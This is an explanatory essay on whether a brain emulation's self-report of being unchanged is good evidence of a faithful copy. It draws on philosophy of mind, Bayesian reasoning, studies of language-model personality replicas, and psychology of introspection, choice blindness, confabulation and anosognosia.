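Functionalists, who hold that the mind depends on how a system is organized and not on what it is made of, can apply the skeptical argument to biological people too. Someone commenting online on Mogensen's paper points out that introspection detects only causal and functional details that a brain and its simulation share, so it gives a biological brain no better reason to believe in its own consciousness than it gives a simulated one. If the emulated Dave's report isn't evidence because he would have said the same thing anyway, then the original Dave's report wasn't evidence either.

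The doubter can answer that he never relied on Dave's word alone. He knows that he himself is conscious, and Dave has the same kind of brain. That is reasonable, but then his evidence is the resemblance between their brains, and the two sides still disagree about whether the resemblance that matters is in material or in organization. The functionalist has shown that Dave's report is no better as evidence than his emulation's, but this doesn't make either report more informative.

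Schwitzgebel doesn't think silicon brains would be unconscious, but his reason for agreeing with Chalmers's conclusion doesn't depend on testimony. He argues that the universe probably contains many intelligent species built very differently from us, and that it would be remarkable luck if humans were among the few made of material that can support consciousness.

People often miss large changes in what they are looking at, which is called change blindness. Some don't notice when, after a brief interruption, a different person has replaced the one they were talking to. Schwitzgebel has said that such cases should make us less confident that Dave would notice the effects of the switch. Another functionalist reply is that people could have noticed these changes, and can usually see the difference if someone points it out. Dave could never notice the change from red to blue, however carefully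 he looked and whatever anyone told him, and it is much harder to believe in a difference in experience that is cut off from everything a person can think, say or do.

Schwitzgebel answers that Chalmers set up the case to hide the difference, so we shouldn't be surprised that it stays hidden. That explains why Dave would miss a difference if there were one, but it gives no reason to think that there could be one.

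### Silicon and faulty copies

In assessing a real emulation, it matters a good deal whether the subject merely missed a change or could never have detected it. The case against testimony is strongest for differences that leave every signal in the brain unchanged. Whether silicon feels anything might be such a difference, and if it is, no number of reports can settle the question.

Unlike the supposed emptiness of silicon, a lost memory can change what an emulated person says. Suppose a bad scan has removed Dave's memory of his sister's wedding. The emulated brain no longer does everything that Dave's did, so when somebody mentions the wedding, the emulated Dave may say that he can't remember it. A change of mood would normally have effects too. A man who has become depressed makes different choices, may speak more slowly, and may answer differently when a friend asks how he is. A depression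 would be as undetectable as the supposed emptiness only if it affected none of these things, and few people would call that a depression.

So reports may be able to show that this copy's memory or mood has changed, even if they cannot show that silicon is conscious. Udell and Schwitzgebel come close to saying this themselves. They doubt that questioning a patient during gradual replacement could reveal whether consciousness had survived, but they think it might help confirm that the chips had kept the right functional structure.

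With a faulty copy, the likelihood ratio need not be 1. Suppose that every faithful emulation would say "nothing has changed," and that half of those with a certain fault would complain instead. The report "nothing has changed" would then be twice as probable from a faithful emulation as from one with the fault. If only one in a hundred faulty emulations would complain, the same report would be almost no evidence against the fault.

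## The view that the report is an instrument with a measurable error

On the third view of testimony, an emulated subject's report is like a thermometer reading. Something caused it, and investigators have to explain it whether it is right or wrong. How far they should rely on it depends on how often such reports are wrong, and in which direction. The most important question on this view is how many faulty emulations would complain, whether half of them or only one in a hundred. That is a question of fact, though nobody can answer it yet.

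### Recording what the subject believes

Heterophenomenology is a method of studying another person's experience without deciding in advance whether what they say about it is true. Dennett, who named the method, describes it in *Who's On First?* (2003) as ordinary good practice in psychology. The investigator starts with the sounds the subject makes, interprets them as statements, and uses these to list what the subject believes about its own experience. The subject has complete authority over how things seem to it, but no authority over what is actually happening inside it.

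Dennett admits that this can be creepy. If you burst into his laboratory shouting that the building was on fire, he would write down that you believed it was on fire and ask what it was like to believe that. If an emulated subject said "I feel just as I did before the scan", the team would likewise record the belief and look for its cause. The feelings might match, the scan might have altered both the feelings and the memory of them, or the subject might have said what it had always expected to say without comparing anything.

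One of Dennett's examples comes close to the emulated subject's position. Experimenters flash a word on a screen and immediately cover it with a pattern. People say they saw no word, but those shown "cold" are more likely to complete "fri_" as "frigid", and those shown "scared" tend to write "fright". However honest they are, they cannot tell whether they were never conscious of the word or were conscious of it and forgot at once. A well-confirmed theory of what people can do unconsciously might settle the matter, but then they would learn the answer from the theory. An emulated subject whose memories had changed along with its feelings would be equally unable to tell that its feelings had changed.

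Chalmers prefers a different rule, which the psychologist Max Velmans calls critical phenomenology. Under this rule, researchers accept what people say about their experience unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. In *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology*, Velmans agrees that such reports can be wrong and that it is reasonable to start out neutral. Dennett challenged both men to name an experiment that their rule permits and his forbids. Chalmers conceded that the two approaches allow the same experiments and said they differ in how they interpret the results. That difference shrinks with an emulated subject, because the possibility that the scan missed synapses is a specific reason to doubt the subject's reports.

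A neutral investigator can still give some reports more weight than others. Dennett points out that signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1960s, requires them to allow for the subject's response criterion, meaning how much of a difference the subject has to notice before mentioning it. Two emulated subjects might sense the same slight flatness in music, but only one might think it worth reporting. A subject who feared being switched off for complaining might mention only very large differences.

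### One test in a battery

In a talk on neural prosthetics, the neuroscientist Randal Koene (2006) asked whether someone whose brain had become an emulation could tell us that personal identity had survived. He then asked whether subjective experience had to stay unaltered at all. He insisted that the result must not be a "washed-out copy", but he proposed a functional standard. Groups of neurons respond a little differently on each occasion, and he suggested that changes to individual neurons don't matter so long as the group's response stays within its usual range.

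Anyone who applies this standard to self-reports has to know how much they usually vary. Suppose Dave answers the question "Do you feel the way you did last week?" on twenty days before the scan. He will probably say no on some of them, because he slept badly or had good news. Without that record, nobody can tell whether an emulated Dave who feels slightly off is showing a fault in the emulation or Dave's normal variation.

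Linssen and Koene propose a test battery in which self-report is one kind of measurement alongside observed behavior and reaction times. In the Stroop test, for example, people see the word "red" printed in green and have to name the color of the ink, which gives a speed and an error rate. Other tests are questionnaires about planning and self-control, or ask for specific personal memories. Linssen and Koene would check each test for reliability (whether it gives consistent results) and validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to measure). A sameness report could easily be reliable without being valid, since an emulated subject might say every morning that nothing has changed and be wrong each time.

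They call even a comprehensive battery of tests "necessary, but not sufficient", partly because the choice of tests will keep changing and depends on whom the testers trust. A simpler reason is that an altered emulation might pass, and a pass is weak evidence of faithfulness if most altered emulations would pass too.

### What a report does to the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much a report should change someone's confidence. The odds that an emulation is faithful are the probability that it is faithful divided by the probability that it is altered. After the report, they become

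odds after = odds before × P(report if faithful) / P(report if altered)

where the fraction is the likelihood ratio.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that, before anyone asks, an emulation is as likely to be faithful as altered. A faithful emulation says "same" 95% of the time and "different" on its off days. An altered emulation that can still monitor itself properly says "same" 40% of the time. Hearing "same" then multiplies the odds of fidelity by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, and raises its probability from 50% to about 70%. If the alteration has also damaged this ability, so that the altered emulation says "same" 90% of the time, the ratio is only about 1.06 and the probability rises to about 51%.

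| | Self-monitoring intact | Self-monitoring damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Altered emulation says "same" | 40% | 90% |
| Probability that it is faithful, after "same" | 70% | 51% |
| Probability that it is altered, after "different" | 92% | 67% |

An emulation's answer that it is "different" is much stronger evidence than an answer that it is the "same". Faithful emulations say "different" only one time in twenty, so an altered emulation that says it one time in ten is still twice as likely to say it. Faithful emulations usually say "same", but altered ones often do too, so that answer does little to distinguish them.

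This asymmetry depends on faithful emulations rarely complaining, which may be false. If 30% of them said "different" because life without a biological body felt strange, a complaint would be only twice as likely from an altered emulation with intact self-monitoring as from a faithful one. It would be a third as likely from an altered emulation with damaged self-monitoring, so "different" would be mild evidence against that kind of damage. Engineers who didn't know how often faithful emulations complain might scrap a sound emulation and keep a damaged one.

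In practice, they wouldn't know whether the subject's self-monitoring was intact either. Suppose it is damaged in half of all altered emulations. With the original figures, an answer of "same" then raises the probability of fidelity to 59%. About 69% of the altered emulations that say "same" have damaged self-monitoring, so asking the question mostly identifies altered subjects who could notice the problem.

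Asking the same subject repeatedly wouldn't help much. Investigators can multiply the likelihood ratios from several answers only if the errors in those answers are independent, and damaged self-monitoring would affect every answer. A Stroop test result or a childhood memory that a sister can confirm would add more than a tenth assurance from the subject, because it could be wrong for different reasons. Experimenters would have to measure the actual error rates in subjects whose condition they already knew.

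### When engineers tune the model to the answer

The numbers also depend on how the engineers built the model, since they would have to fit the values that the scan left out. Linssen and Koene propose optimizing models for fidelity within a budget, but they don't want the tests to become scores to improve. Engineers will find it hard to do both if the self-report questionnaire is one of the tests they optimize for.

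In the extreme case, the engineers adjust the model until the emulated person answers "same". Every finished model then gives that answer, whether it is faithful or altered, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the answer adds no further evidence. The adjustments might have corrected the fault, or they might have changed only what the person says about it, and the report doesn't distinguish between the two.

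Discarding any model that complains and rebuilding it from new scan data would be different, because it would raise the share of faithful models if each attempt had an independent chance of being faithful. On the first set of figures, with self-monitoring intact, about 70% of the models that passed would be faithful. But that 70% already takes into account the model's answer of "same", so nobody should count the answer as further evidence when the model repeats it to a customer.

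Engineers could also keep some tests out of the fitting. They might fit the model to recordings of Dave's brain and ask about his feelings only once, at the end. Koene distinguishes two ways of building an emulation. Engineers can measure what groups of neurons do and reproduce that, or they can copy each element as exactly as possible and so capture effects that nobody knows how to elicit or measure. A report of "same" is better evidence if it comes from a model built the second way and not tuned toward that answer.

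Relatives and staff could influence the answer too. Dennett warns that an experimenter and a subject can unwittingly talk each other into shared beliefs, citing Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioners. Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human*, argue that whether a synthetic person believes it is the original will depend largely on how others treat it. They compare such a person to the present Dalai Lama. Tibetan Buddhists recognized him at age two as the reincarnation of his predecessor, whose disciples then raised him in that role. A willing child learns to behave as people who remember the dead monk expect, which seems to confirm that they chose correctly.

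The comparison is weaker for a brain emulation, which would wake up already convinced. But a family who answered every hesitation with "you were always like that" could gradually talk an altered emulation out of reporting a real change, which is another reason to question the emulation before it meets the family.

### Replicas built from records

A program can also make the claim without containing anything copied from a brain. Martine Rothblatt, the founder of the Terasem movement, was an early advocate of building such replicas. Bamford and Danaher describe the idea as using information about a person, including psychological self-analyses, to set the parameters of a generic humanoid robot. In 2012 Rothblatt described an experiment meant to determine whether such a software mind continued the original person's identity. Language models have since made such replicas easy to build, and researchers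 have begun to measure how closely the replicas match the people they imitate.

In *Who are you?* (2026), Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues built a replica of Wellyanto. They gave it access to 434,085 messages from ten years of his conversations, the results of a 120-item personality test, a description of his writing style, and an autobiography that he wrote in an hour. Twenty of his friends then chatted by text with two unnamed partners and had to say which was him. In ten rounds, the partners were the replica and another friend pretending to be Wellyanto, and the replica was picked seven times. In twenty rounds, the partners were the replica and Wellyanto himself, and he was picked thirteen times. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from guessing. The language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was well out of date by the time the paper appeared.

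The replica doesn't need to look inward to talk like Wellyanto, because its prompt contains his name and an instruction to imitate him. Its behavior gave it away, when anything did. It overused his emojis, and it didn't push back when a friend called it incompetent, although Wellyanto would have. One friend recognized the real Wellyanto when he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The replica received the same exchange but didn't follow up on it.

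*IMPersona* (2025) used judges who knew the person being imitated. The best replica, a model trained further on the person's messages and given a memory system, passed 44% of the time. The best model that relied on a prompt alone passed 25% of the time. Both figures measure how well a replica can fool friends in conversation, which is much easier than reproducing what someone thinks and feels.

Other researchers compare a replica's answers with the person's own. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park and colleagues (2024) made over 1,000 replicas from two-hour interviews. According to Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, the replicas matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. This is a sensible standard because a faithful emulation needs to match the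 original only within the original's normal variation.

A replica's high score may have little to do with the individual it copies. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested replicas that were each given one person's answers to over 500 questions. Replicas made from the same data had scored 88% on earlier tests by a similar measure. Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes and scored each answer as 1 minus its distance from the person's own answer, as a share of the possible range, so 1 is a perfect match. The replicas averaged 0.748. A model given only demographic facts such as the person's age, income and politics scored 0.746, and one given nothing about the person scored 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629.

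A score of 0.748 is hard to interpret without knowing what a model with no personal information would score, and a sameness report needs the same comparison. Peng and colleagues also checked whether people who gave higher answers than others had replicas that did too. The average correlation was only 0.20, though this was higher than the 0.08 for the model with no personal information. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly concludes from personality questionnaires that low average error does not by itself show that a model reflects the individual.

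Even correct answers about oneself may have little to do with how one acts. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, show how this can happen in a program that retrieves its instructions from memory as it needs them. It might load its name at one step, its role at the next, and a rule about privacy at a third. It can answer a question about each correctly without ever having all three active when it decides what to do. They propose logging the program's internal states to measure how often all the instructions are active at once.

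A brain doesn't load its character from files, so this exact fault is specific to language models. But an emulated Dave could truthfully say that he values patience and loves his daughter, and still snap at her whenever she interrupted him. Interviewers who asked about each trait separately would miss this inconsistency.

### Where the three views disagree

Error rates can't settle whether silicon feels anything, because experimenters would have no independent way of telling which subjects to count as errors. The skeptics' disagreement with Chalmers over faulty copies depends more on facts about people, and evidence can bear on these:

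- When people describe their own feelings and motives, are they observing them, or working out what someone in their position would probably feel?
- Can a person lose something as large as their sight, go on reasoning well about everything else, and not notice? Chalmers's trust in rational subjects depends on the answer being no.
- Do people notice when their own character changes, or do their families see it first?
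- Would the errors in a scan usually leave self-monitoring intact, or damage it along with whatever else they damaged?
- How often would someone who had not changed at all wake up from the procedure and say that they had?

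## Whether people's accounts of themselves come from observing themselves

An emulated person might say that it still plays the piano to relax, or that it has never cared much about money. Such statements sound like observations, but people can also produce them by working out what someone in their position would probably feel or think. Psychologists can sometimes tell the two apart by secretly changing something that affects a person's behavior and then asking the person to explain the behavior.

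### Reasons for a choice

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe several tests of this kind. In one, they asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

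In another test, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Memorizing the pairs raised the share who gave the word the pairs were meant to prompt (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students still remembered nearly all the pairs, but hardly any mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

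Nisbett and Wilson think that when people are asked for their reasons, they judge what would be a plausible cause instead of looking back at what went on in their minds. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that no one he strongly disliked was there.

If that is right, an outsider should be able to explain someone's judgments as well as the person can. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with women who read a job applicant's file. Versions of the file differed in whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a car accident. Some readers also expected to meet her. The readers rated her on four qualities and said how much each of these facts had influenced each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how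 such facts would affect their own ratings. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Quality rated | Readers' explanations and the real effects | Readers' explanations and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Both the readers and the outsiders were right about intelligence, where everybody knows that grades are supposed to count. On the other three qualities, both groups were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that even an accurate report shows self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

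That standard would suit an emulated subject. Suppose the emulated Dave says he dislikes crowded trains because of the noise. If his sister, knowing nothing about the emulation, would have given the same answer for him, his answer may come from a belief about himself that the scan copied, and engineers can learn little from it about how he now reacts to noise.

The studies have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson point out themselves. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and a student who credited his mother's laundry may have been partly right, since the word pairs were only one of several influences. Two psychologists who objected to the job-applicant study's statistical tests reanalyzed it and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own thinking. *Telling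 Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study tested the wrong thing, because shoppers who didn't know what had caused their decision might still have been able to observe themselves making it. This is a fair distinction, but an engineer looking for a fault in an emulation would usually be asking about causes.

### Opinions that people think they always held

Two other experiments in Nisbett and Wilson's review come closer to a sameness report, because the experimenters asked people to compare their present opinion with an earlier one.

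In the first, by Goethals and Reckman, high school students gave their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing to integrate schools. A week or two later, students who agreed about busing met in groups of three to discuss it. A fourth student, secretly working for the experimenters, argued persistently against their view. The opponents of busing became much less opposed, and most of its supporters turned against it. The experimenters then asked everyone to recall their original answers, reminding them that the experimenters had those answers on file and would check how accurately they were recalled.

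Students who had not taken part in a discussion remembered their answers well. On average, the former supporters of busing recalled having been against it, and more so than the original opponents recalled. None of the students said the discussion had changed their position.

Bem and McConnell found something similar with people who wrote an essay against their own views. The writers' opinions shifted, but when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. In the theory behind this method, people change their minds after writing such an essay if they feel they chose to write it. Vaidis and colleagues (2024) tested this across many laboratories in *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance*, and their results cast doubt on whether the method gives robust evidence for the theory. The essay result therefore needs more caution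 than the busing experiment, which is more than fifty years old but doesn't depend on that theory, since the students had only heard a lot of arguments.

If the finding holds, it weakens sameness reports as evidence. The students were healthy and knew what they now thought about busing, but they wrongly assumed they had always thought so. An emulated subject whose opinions had shifted in the scan could make the same mistake even if the scan had copied its memories perfectly. A questionnaire completed before the scan would reveal the error, as the original answer sheets did for the students.

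### Defending a choice they didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving false reasons. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some rounds, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain the choice. In three of the fifteen rounds, he used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

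The team excluded two people who had spotted how the trick worked, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of them (13%) at the time. The total was no more than 26% even after adding every swap they pointed to later, including guesses by people who also picked out unswapped photographs. Participants did not notice swaps more often when the two faces looked less alike, but they did notice somewhat more when they had unlimited time to choose.

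People explained the swapped photographs with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the ones they had chosen. Some gave reasons that could not have been their original ones, such as praising a woman's dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others accidentally described the face they had chosen, saying they liked her smile while holding a picture of someone solemn. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical explanation for why true and false accounts were so similar, which is that people may be making up their reasons most of the time. Their data don't establish this, since a true explanation and an invented one could easily sound alike.

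At the end, the experimenters described the trick as a hypothetical experiment to people who had shown no sign of suspicion. Of those who had missed every swap, 84% said they would have noticed such a swap. For the same reason, an emulated person's assurance that "I'd know if something were wrong" deserves little weight.

The effect also occurs with tastes and smells. The same group later let people sample two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the contents of the containers before they tried their favorite again. The tasters detected at most a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavors were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. They may have been right about how the jam in their mouths tasted, but they missed that it differed from the one they had just chosen. *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making* (McLaughlin and Somerville,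 2013) describes the main finding of this research as holding up even when experimenters account for attention, engagement with the task and social pressure.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg extended the trick to moral opinions in 2012. They asked 160 people how far they agreed with a list of moral statements, some about issues then in the news. When participants turned the page, a strip of paper came away, leaving two statements reversed but the ratings unchanged. The experimenters then asked them to explain their answers. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of the two. Many argued fluently for the opposite of the view they had given a few minutes earlier.

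If people noticed only 26% of changes, their reports that nothing had changed would be nearly useless as evidence. If they complained about 26% of swapped photographs and never about an unswapped one, silence would be about 1.35 times (1/0.74) as probable without a swap as with one. It would raise someone's confidence that the photograph was the right one from 50% to only 57%. But nobody had told these participants to look for swaps, and Johansson and colleagues have no doubt that most people would have spotted them immediately if told to look. So interviewers should ask an emulated subject directly whether particular things have changed, rather than wait for it to complain.

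### What the speaking half of the brain explains

Some of the most striking false explanations come from people whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibers joining the two halves of the brain, to control severe epilepsy. In most people, the left hemisphere produces speech. Each hemisphere controls the opposite hand and receives what appears on the opposite side of the field of view, so after the operation an experimenter can show something to one hemisphere without the other seeing it.

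In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the left hemisphere of a teenager known as P.S. and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. The shovel went with the snow, which his speaking hemisphere had not seen. When they asked him to explain, he replied at once that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

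P.S. could have said that he had no idea why his left hand had chosen a shovel. He spoke sensibly about other things, so this kind of error doesn't require a general breakdown in reasoning. It challenges Chalmers's premise less than it may seem to, because P.S. was wrong about why his hand had moved, and the premise is about whether people can judge the experiences they are attending to. For an emulation, the worrying case is a fault in a part of the brain that affects behavior but doesn't send information about its own workings to the parts that produce speech. If such a fault makes the emulated Dave avoid his old friends, he may wrongly attribute this to being busy.

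These patients also show that a person's report of feeling the same can reveal little about a large physical change. Gazzaniga, who studied them for decades, wrote that they typically reported feeling no different after the operation. Some did notice that something was wrong when their hands worked against each other, such as when one unbuttoned a shirt that the other was buttoning, but they noticed this by observing their own behavior, much as a relative could.

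Researchers disagree about how divided these patients are, so it is hard to say whether those who felt no different were mistaken. On the traditional view, the operation leaves two separate streams of consciousness, and only the left hemisphere can answer questions about the operation. The left hemisphere keeps its own memories and its own half of the visual field, so perhaps it truthfully reports that little has changed, but it can't report what the right hemisphere experiences. Yaïr Pinto and colleagues challenged this view in 2017 after testing two patients. The patients could say whether and where a shape had appeared anywhere in their field of view, and could respond with either hand, but they could not compare a shape on the left with one on the right. Pinto's team concluded that the operation had divided perception but left a single conscious person. Gazzaniga and others replied that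 each hemisphere has some control over both sides of the body, and that the two can pass each other cues through small movements. Few such patients are left to study, and their reports can't settle the question, since both views predict that the patient will speak as one person.

### False memories told in good faith

Doctors have long known confabulation as a symptom of certain kinds of memory loss, including Korsakoff's syndrome, which is caused by a lack of vitamin B1, usually after years of heavy drinking. A patient who has been in the hospital for weeks may say that he was at the office yesterday and describe a meeting. Often the details are real memories from the wrong time. The neurologist Armin Schnider described a 58-year-old woman who insisted, after an aneurysm burst in her brain, that she had to go home and feed her baby, although her child was over 30. Patients like her may be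 so sure of what they say that they act on it, for instance by trying to leave for work.

The main explanation is that these patients fail to check whether what they remember really happened, and when. Damage to the lower part of the frontal lobes can disrupt this check. Schnider tested the idea by asking patients to look through a series of pictures and point out any that appeared twice. He then showed them the same pictures in a new order and asked them to point out only repeats within the new series. Patients who confabulated kept choosing pictures that they had seen only once in the new series but remembered from the old one. Other patients with severe memory loss made this mistake much less often. Researchers still disagree about whether the failed check mainly concerns time and present reality or the accuracy of memories more generally.

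Healthy people do something similar on a smaller scale. If someone presses them for details of a story they half remember, they make some up.

It matters whether a bad scan damages an emulation's memories or its ability to check them. If an emulated Dave has lost his memory of his sister's wedding but can still check his memories, he will probably admit the gap. If he can't, he may describe his cousin's wedding as his sister's and sound as certain as he does about his own birthday.

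### When people do observe themselves

Nisbett and Wilson accept that a person knows what he is paying attention to and what he is sensing now, and that he knows more than observers do about his emotions, opinions and plans. Schwitzgebel, as noted earlier, doubts that people know even their current experience this well. But the experiments on stockings and photographs tested people's explanations and comparisons, so they give no reason to doubt someone who says his back hurts.

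In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) explain why some reports are better than others. In their model, people can report whatever they are attending to because it is in short-term memory, which holds a small amount of information for a few seconds. If they are asked later, or asked about something they never attended to, they have to infer the answer. People can report little about well-practiced skills because they perform them without attending to the steps.

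People who report their thoughts as they have them can be very accurate. In one experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, participants sorted cards while stating the rule they were following. Their choices matched the stated rule on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

Ericsson and Simon argue that Nisbett and Wilson's questions encouraged guessing. The interviewers often asked too late, and asked about motives instead of what had gone through the person's mind. Some questions couldn't be answered from memory. For example, a participant can't remember why he accepted stronger electric shocks than people in another group, because he never compared himself with them. This criticism is good, and the question "Do you feel as you did before the scan?" has similar defects. To answer it, the emulated subject has to compare his current state with one he may never have attended to, and that may be days or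 years in the past.

The best recent evidence for self-observation is in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between movies. Each option had nine features, such as size and kitchen quality for the homes. The participants then said how much each feature had mattered, and the researchers compared these answers with the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of movies. A group of 147 decision scientists and other experts had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

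Some people chose by a single feature and only had to name it. Excluding them lowered the correlations only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. The researchers also applied Nisbett and Wilson's test by showing each person's choices to an observer and paying the observer to work out what had mattered. The choosers' own reports explained two to five times as much of the variation in the weights as the observers' reports did. So the choosers seem to have known something that couldn't be inferred from their behavior, although Morris and colleagues allow that it might have been background knowledge about their own tastes.

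The conditions favored accurate self-reports, because the features were laid out in a table and the researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Accuracy varied from near perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as insightful were no more accurate. So anyone who wanted to know how accurately Dave reports on himself would have to test him before the scan.

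People can sometimes report an influence they might be expected to miss or deny. In *How does explicit reliability guide choices*, participants were swayed by sources they knew to be right only half the time. They admitted this afterward, and reported a stronger influence when more of these sources had favored their choice.

Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, offers a way to reconcile the two sets of findings. In a famous experiment, people concentrating on another task failed to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the scene, though they would easily have seen it if they had been paying attention. Morris suggests that people also miss much of their own thinking because they aren't paying attention to it. The evidence is mostly indirect, such as the experience of therapists who teach patients to notice automatic thoughts. If Morris is right, someone planning to be scanned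 could train in advance to report their own thinking more accurately.

### Which reports to discount

This evidence weakens explanations most. An emulated person who says "I still love this song because it reminds me of my father" may well love the song, but the reason is weak evidence until someone checks it. Memories also need checking, however confidently the person reports them, particularly if the scan might have damaged the frontal lobes. The same is true of claims about traits when they amount to explanations of behavior. Someone who says "I lose my temper in traffic" may be repeating what he has always believed about himself, so putting him in a simulated traffic jam would be a better test.

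These experiments cast much less doubt on reports of present sensations. If the emulated Dave says that the coffee tastes bitter, none of them gives a reason to think he is wrong, though they can't show that an emulation tastes anything. The evidence doesn't support or undermine identity claims such as "I am Dave."

Reports of sameness are less reliable than reports about the present, because the busing students and the jam tasters were wrong about the past and the comparison, not about the present. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a record of someone's thoughts is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains." A subject that says "The coffee tastes bitter" is describing something it has noticed, while "Nothing has changed" may mean only that it has noticed no change.

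## Whether people notice that an ability is gone

Participants in the experiments on choices and opinions missed fairly small changes, such as a swapped photograph. An emulated person might have lost something much larger, such as the sense of smell or the use of an arm. Most people notice losses of that size, but after some kinds of brain damage, people who cannot move an arm say that they can, and blind people say that they can see. This unawareness of one's own deficit, when caused by brain damage or disease, is called anosognosia.

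### Patients who say they can move a paralyzed arm

The French neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word "anosognosia" in 1914 to describe two patients who had lost the use of their left side after a stroke in the right half of the brain. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* quotes him as saying that they "were unaware of or seemed to be unaware" of the problem. His caution was reasonable, because a doctor cannot easily tell a patient who doesn't know about the problem from one who won't admit it.

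The bedside examination has changed little in forty years. The doctor asks a general question, such as "Why are you in the hospital?", and then asks about the left arm. If the patient says the arm is fine, she asks him to touch her hand with it, and then asks whether he has done so. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025) describes the usual scoring. Patients score 0 if they mention the paralysis in reply to the general question, 1 if they mention it when asked about the limb, 2 if they admit it only after failing to move the limb, and 3 if they never admit it. Doctors usually count a score of 2 or 3 as anosognosia.

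Some patients believe they have just moved a limb that they cannot move. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* quotes a description of a woman known as CR, who always said that her left arm worked. When her examiners asked her to use it, she tried, and after a few seconds she seemed satisfied with the result.

The best figures come from *Anosognosia for hemiplegia* (2010), in which Vocat, Staub and colleagues followed patients with a weak or paralyzed left arm after a right-hemisphere stroke. They saw 50 patients at about three days, 44 at about a week and 19 at six months or later. The table gives the share who had still not acknowledged the weakness at each point in the examination.

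| | 3 days | 1 week | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a general question | 50% | 43% | 11% |
| After a question about the arm | 32% | 18% | 5% |
| After trying and failing to move it | 18% | 7% | 5% |

A few patients had regained their strength by the later examinations, but leaving them out makes little difference. The six-month figure of 5% represents a single patient. According to Beccherle and colleagues, other studies have found rates from 15% to 54.1%, depending on how researchers assessed awareness.

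Some of the improvement may not be real. Beccherle and colleagues warn that patients who hear the same questions repeatedly can learn which answers the staff expect. An emulated subject questioned every morning could do the same. Interviews also miss patients who have trouble speaking, which is common after left-hemisphere strokes. A test that uses drawings of everyday actions found signs of unawareness in 40% of 33 such patients, a higher rate than verbal interviews would suggest.

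### Patients who say they can see

Anton syndrome, the denial of blindness that Chalmers discusses, follows damage to the visual areas at the back of the brain. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes a woman of 83 who walked into objects but denied any loss of sight and invented descriptions of her surroundings. *Anton syndrome* (Romozzi, Lucioli and colleagues, 2022) describes a man of the same age who said he could see, but made no eye contact and did not react when something seemed about to hit his eyes. His pupils still responded to light and his eyes moved normally, because the damage was in his brain, not his eyes.

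Losing sight in this way does not by itself make someone deny the loss. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* describes a man who had strokes on both sides of the visual cortex at about 52. Afterward he could only tell light from dark, and he did not deny his loss of sight. Five years later, further strokes took his sight again, and this time he denied it. The later strokes presumably damaged something he needed in order to recognize the loss.

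### How a loss can escape notice

When someone reaches for a cup, the brain sends a command to the arm, predicts what the movement will feel and look like, and compares the prediction with the sensory feedback. It normally corrects small mismatches without the person's knowledge, and the person becomes aware only of large ones. The Psychologist describes one kind of experiment in which healthy people said they had drawn straight lines when their hands had gone off course, because false visual feedback hid the error. People notice the discrepancy only when it exceeds about 15 degrees.

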